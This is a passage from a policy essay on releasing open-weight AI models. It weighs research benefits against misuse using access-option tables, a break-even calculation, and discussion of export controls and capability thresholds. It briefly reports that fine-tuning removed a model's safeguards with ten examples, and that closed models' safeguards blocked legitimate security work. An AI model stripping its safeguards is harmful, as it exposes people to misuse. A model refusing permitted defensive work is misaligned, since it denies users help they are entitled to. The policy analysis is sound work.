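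Researchers who share a closed model have less of this protection. Outsiders could test with prompts alone whether GPT-4 had memorised a benchmark, but they could not have retrained it with random rewards of their own design. After a shutdown, they could not test it at all. Since 95 per cent of closed-model papers use OpenAI's products, a similar flaw in them would affect more studies, and it would also be harder to trace.

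A shared model also makes methods comparable. If ten groups test ten methods on Qwen, readers can rank the methods, though perhaps only for Qwen. If each group uses a different model, readers can't tell whether a high score comes from the method or the model. Testing all ten methods on two unrelated model families avoids both problems but doubles the computing bill, which a small university group may not be able to afford. Reviewers could reasonably ask for the second family when a paper claims its method works on language models in general, and accept a single family when the claim is only about Qwen.

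## What the evidence implies for release decisions

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider how people might misuse the model, how much business it would lose to competitors, and that it can never take the weights back. The developer should also consider how publishing the weights would change what researchers work on. This effect is harder to value, because whether a shift from one problem to another is good depends on which problems one thinks matter more.

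All of these effects depend on what people could use instead. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The release therefore probably added little to that risk and, by the same reasoning, little to research that those other models already supported. A developer who argues that a release is safe because equivalents exist cannot easily also claim that it opens a new field of study.

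The two effects need not shrink together, though. Researchers who want to know how OpenAI trains its models learn more from gpt-oss than from Moonshot's Kimi K2, but who made the model doesn't matter to someone planning harm. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, also warns that small additions to risk can build up over successive releases. If each of ten releases raised a risk by 2 per cent, together they would raise it by about 22 per cent.

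### What each kind of access allows

Developers have more choices than open or closed. The table compares seven.

| Option | Research it allows | Who can take part | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting API | Tests of behaviour, much red-teaming, many applications | Anyone who accepts the terms and pays | Yes, at any time |
| Fine-tuning API | The same, plus training on new data by the developer's methods | Paying customers | Yes |
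| Vetted researcher access | Whatever the two sides agree, up to full use of the weights | People the developer selects | Yes, unless a copy leaks |
| Hosted internal access | Reading and changing activations, within limits that protect the weights | Anyone the host admits, even without powerful computers | Yes |
| Delayed release | API research at first, then everything that weights allow | Customers first, then everyone | Only until the release date |
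| Weights | Any experiment on the finished model, including compression and new training methods | Anyone with enough computing power | No |
| Weights with data and checkpoints | Also tracing behaviour to training text and watching abilities develop | The same people, though retraining costs far more | No |

The power to withdraw a model can limit harm, but it also exposes research on that model to interruption. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*,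 which argues against such restrictions. Any outside group halfway through a study of either model would have had to stop, whereas the order could not have interrupted work on a downloaded copy.

A developer that delays release keeps the option of publishing later, whereas published weights cannot be recalled. RedMonk judges that most delays now have commercial reasons. Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a model appears, while American ones often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. Z.AI used this interval for safety testing with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues describe how it first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

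Releasing the weights of closed models after a much longer delay could help people who study those models. Open models have long surpassed GPT-4, for example, so its weights would offer little to anyone planning misuse. Researchers could use the weights to rerun old experiments and look inside a model they could previously only prompt. OpenAI would still have to consider what the weights might reveal about its methods.

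### A break-even calculation

Suppose that publishing a model's weights leads to 1,000 extra papers, and that 8.3 per cent of them are on safety, the same share as at the leading machine-learning conferences in 2026. That gives 83 safety papers and 917 others. Let *v* be the value of a safety paper and *h* the harm done by any other paper. The extra research is worth having if

83 × *v* > 917 × *h*

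which means that *v* must be more than about 11 times *h*. Someone who believes that all other AI research brings dangerous systems closer, and so counts every such paper as a cost, should welcome the extra research only if a safety paper does about 11 times as much good as another paper does harm. The total number of papers doesn't affect this ratio, which is

break-even ratio = (1 − safety share) ÷ safety share

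The next table changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Safety papers added | Other papers added | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the 2026 conferences | 83 | 917 | 11 |
| Interpretability does not count as safety | 60 | 940 | 16 |
| Safety share of 2 per cent, as in all AI research up to 2023 | 20 | 980 | 49 |
| Twice the 2026 safety share | 166 | 834 | 5 |
| Hosted access would already have produced 60 safety papers and 200 others | 23 | 717 | 31 |

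The second row assumes that interpretability makes up 28 per cent of safety papers, its share of the whole count since 2019. The third and fourth rows matter because 8.3 per cent is an average over all accepted papers, whereas the decision depends on the papers that a particular release adds. Nobody has measured the mix of papers added by any release. If a developer already sells access to the model, publishing the weights mainly adds work that prompting could not support. That work includes interpretability, but also compression and new ways of fine-tuning, so the share could be above or below 8.3 per cent.

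The last row compares publishing weights to offering hosted access, rather than to offering no access. In this invented case, hosted access would have produced most of the safety papers and few of the others. Publishing the weights then adds only 23 safety papers, and each must do 31 times as much good as each of the other added papers does harm for publication to break even. But hosted access might have produced the same fraction of both kinds of paper, in which case the ratio would stay at 11. Safety researchers who need to retrain a model, or test whether its safeguards survive retraining, would also get less from a service that only exposes activations.

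Most people would not count all other work as harmful. Suppose that half of the 917 papers each do one unit of harm, and the other half, on subjects such as medicine, each do half a unit of good. The net harm is then about 229 units, and each safety paper has to do only about 2.8 units of good to offset it. If the other papers do more good than harm, the safety papers have no net harm to offset. The hosted-access row then favours publication, because releasing the weights adds 717 useful papers as well as the 23 on safety.

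Papers on problems that open release creates should not count in its favour. If ten of the 83 safety papers only develop safeguards that a closed model would not have needed, only 73 papers count and the ratio rises to about 13.

The calculation so far leaves out misuse, and including it makes the number of papers matter. Suppose a safety paper is worth 20 units and any other paper is worth minus one, so that 1,000 papers have a net value of 743. If the expected harm from misuse is 500, the release still has a net benefit of 243. But if similar open models already exist, the release might add only 100 papers, with a net value of about 74. It would then do more harm than good if the added harm from misuse fell by half, to 250, but would still be slightly beneficial if that harm fell by nine-tenths, to 50. A developer therefore needs to estimate the added research and the added misuse relative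 to the same existing models.

### Which models developers open

Outsiders can study only the models that developers choose to publish, and commercial incentives work against publishing the most advanced ones. Habibi examined 86 models with scores on the MMLU knowledge test. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open model of its time, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. Once he allowed for this lead, the model's own score made no clear difference. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than others to release a model openly, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other companies.

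Habibi's theory explains this pattern by what a company gains from each choice. If it keeps a model closed, it can charge other businesses to use it, and it can charge more when the free alternatives are much worse. If it publishes the weights, outsiders improve the model for free and the company can build those improvements into its own products. A small company has few products that would benefit, while a company that owned nearly all the possible products would gain little because it would already be doing most of the useful work itself. In this theory, companies between these extremes are the most likely to publish.

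The figures are correlations from early models, for which MMLU was still a demanding test. A developer with a large lead may also keep a model closed because it worries about misuse, and Habibi's comparison does not separate that motive from the commercial one. Either way, most outside researchers study models behind the frontier, and a policy that simply permits open release will not give them the best models.

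Past releases are a limited guide because they include only models, such as Llama 2 and R1, that their developers were willing to give away. A model far ahead of every open alternative would have no good substitute, so releasing its weights could redirect more research than any release so far and could also enable more misuse. Economists cannot estimate either effect well from releases of models with a smaller lead.

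A strong open release makes other developers more willing to publish, because it reduces every closed model's lead over the best free alternative. Habibi also argues that a company well ahead of the open models may gain by slowing their progress, and he connects this with large technology companies' calls to regulate open releases. Such a company may sincerely fear misuse, but it also has a financial interest in the rules it recommends.

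### Where open models come from now

Most of the largest and best open models of 2026 are Chinese. RedMonk names two American exceptions, Inkling from Thinking Machines and Nemotron from NVIDIA. It also cites a report that Chinese open models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many different models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in mid-2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report on 20 November that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that the United States has no open alternative that competes on both price and performance.

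Meta used to be the main American supplier of open-weight models, but it launched Muse Spark as a closed product. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes Meta's judgment that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing" and links this to a high-risk result in tests before Meta added safeguards. In August 2026 Meta announced a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish its weights. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta also planned to release the weights of Spark 1.2, a newer version. Researchers who built their methods on Llama therefore cannot count on a successor of comparable standing, though what they learned still applies to the copies they have.

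Companies that publish weights usually earn money from something else. NVIDIA sells chips, IBM sells consulting and software, and Alibaba and Google sell cloud computing. The Chinese government supports the country's developers through an $8 billion investment fund. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon has since released its own open model, Ergo, so views in the industry can change quickly.

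Government decisions could reduce the supply of open-weight models from China. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. The rule does not restrict anyone's use of published weights, but it could slow the training of new models. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls of its own, which CNAS sees as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, existing copies would remain in use, but closed models would move further ahead, widening the gap between the models outsiders can examine and the ones most people use.

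### Openness as a condition of independent safety work

Supporters of open release argue that outsiders need weights to check what developers say about safety. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a Microsoft letter that many technology companies signed in July, says openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety. The signatories say it lets more people examine models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They give no figures for the safety research they expect. Many of them sell chips, hosting or software for open models.

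The argument for releasing weights is strongest for research that no API supports. The university teams that studied emergent misalignment inside open models did not need a developer's permission or have to let a developer choose the question. Safeguards on closed models can also block useful security work. RedMonk reports that when Hugging Face came under attack, it sought help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM, an open model. This is one incident, and a closed developer could fix the problem by exempting trusted defenders.

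Most official and expert accounts assert that open weights benefit research but don't measure the benefit. Bengio and colleagues write that open weights facilitate research and innovation, and that a larger group of researchers makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), credits open models with "unique benefits for research and customization". Tse and colleagues list more benefits, including interpretability, replication and work by groups with few resources. These claims are plausible, and Tse and colleagues correctly identify what some of that research needs. But none of these publications estimates how many researchers changed topics, or assesses whether safety research gained more than capabilities research.

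Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that few studies examine the economic benefits, and they infer those benefits from related fields. They cite one estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and another that open-source software adds about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. Neither estimate covers AI weights specifically. They also cite nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on GitHub in 2024, 98 per cent more than the year before. This figure shows a lot of activity, but not how much of it depended on weights or which problems the programmers chose.

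Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of managing the risks of open-weight models needs openness about research, methods and evaluations, not just weights. A developer that keeps its weights closed can still help outsiders by describing its safety tests in enough detail for them to repeat on an open model. But published methods can also speed up capability research, as DeepSeek's description of R1's training did.

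### Restriction above a capability threshold

Others would allow open release only for models below some level of dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Developers should therefore test a model both as released and after a skilled attacker has retrained it. They sort models into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model in full, should restrict or stage access to a yellow-zone model, and should suspend the release of a red-zone one. A model's zone also depends on how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model might be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable later.

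Such a system works only if developers run the tests, and most don't. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Developers are evidently making irreversible decisions with little of the evidence that a threshold would require.

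European law uses training computation as a rough substitute for a model's ability. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*). A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts by default as posing systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Act does not ban open release above either threshold. A voluntary code advises developers of both open and closed models to take safety measures before release, and states that nobody can fully monitor open models afterwards.

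We can estimate which research a stricter rule at the upper line would affect. A common approximation is

training operations = 6 × parameters × words or word-parts of training text

The median size among open models in language research is 8 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of 10²⁵. A ban on releasing the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would therefore leave most current university work unaffected. It would affect researchers who study behaviour that appears mainly in large models, including some who work on safety.

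Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out a gap in rules based on computation. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Yet researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They did so through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, so closed models can have this weakness too. The developer of a closed model can at least review or stop such training, which the publisher of open weights cannot do.

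Gomes also argues that restricting weights without offering a supervised alternative would push people toward unsupervised channels. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have centres that offer graphics processors, so researchers elsewhere depend on foreign services or on small models they can run themselves. His evidence that people would move to unsupervised channels comes mainly from chip smuggling and from office workers using forbidden chatbots. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not how many researchers would break a rule on weights. University researchers have to publish their methods, so many would probably change subject or use a permitted model instead.

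The United States has no comparable threshold. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later dropped, covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones. The department reasoned that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in the LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox*. In July 2026 White House officials raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that there was still no general ban by October, and instead describes limits on government purchases and measures against copying from closed models.

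The government's voluntary safety review of frontier models apparently excludes open ones. MacCarthy objects that publishing a model's weights does not remove the reasons for testing it, and he wants the government to ban open models that fail. He accepts that determined criminals could still find copies, but most people get weights from a few hosting sites and run them on a few companies' servers, which American law can reach. A ban would therefore probably keep a model out of most American laboratories too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and leave other countries to lead in open ones. Applying the same tests to both kinds of model, as MacCarthy first proposes, would answer part of this objection, but a ban after a failed test would affect open models most, because developers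 cannot withdraw or repair them once they are released.

### Tiered access

Instead of choosing between full release and refusal, a developer can give different people different levels of access. Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, and Tse and colleagues suggest access for vetted researchers or a hosted API while a developer is still evaluating a yellow-zone model. Much safety research could fit within such a system, because the researchers need access to a model's internals but don't need that access to be public.

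The main weakness of vetting is that somebody has to choose the researchers. Much of the new variety in research with engineered mice and with satellite images came from newcomers, and no owner could have listed them all in advance. A developer will tend to admit well-known institutions and projects whose value it already sees. A public body could choose the projects instead, or a host could admit anyone whose experiment does not expose the weights.

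Tiered access can also fail because people get around it. Several groups rebuilt AlphaFold 3 when DeepMind restricted it, and the weights of the first LLaMA soon leaked. Restrictions may therefore delay wider access by only a few months, while some skilled researchers spend their time rebuilding the model. For a dangerous model, the delay could still be worthwhile if defenders use it to prepare.

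Developers could make release decisions easier to judge by writing down what they expect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes a release memorandum that names the affected groups, estimates each group's chance of getting similar abilities with and without the release, and states what would reopen the decision. The proposal includes people who gain access for the first time, but it focuses mainly on misuse. A developer could add a short forecast of which groups would start new research, what they study now, which existing model they would otherwise use, and which of their experiments a hosted service could support. If the developer published the forecast before the release, others could compare it with the papers that appeared over the next two years.
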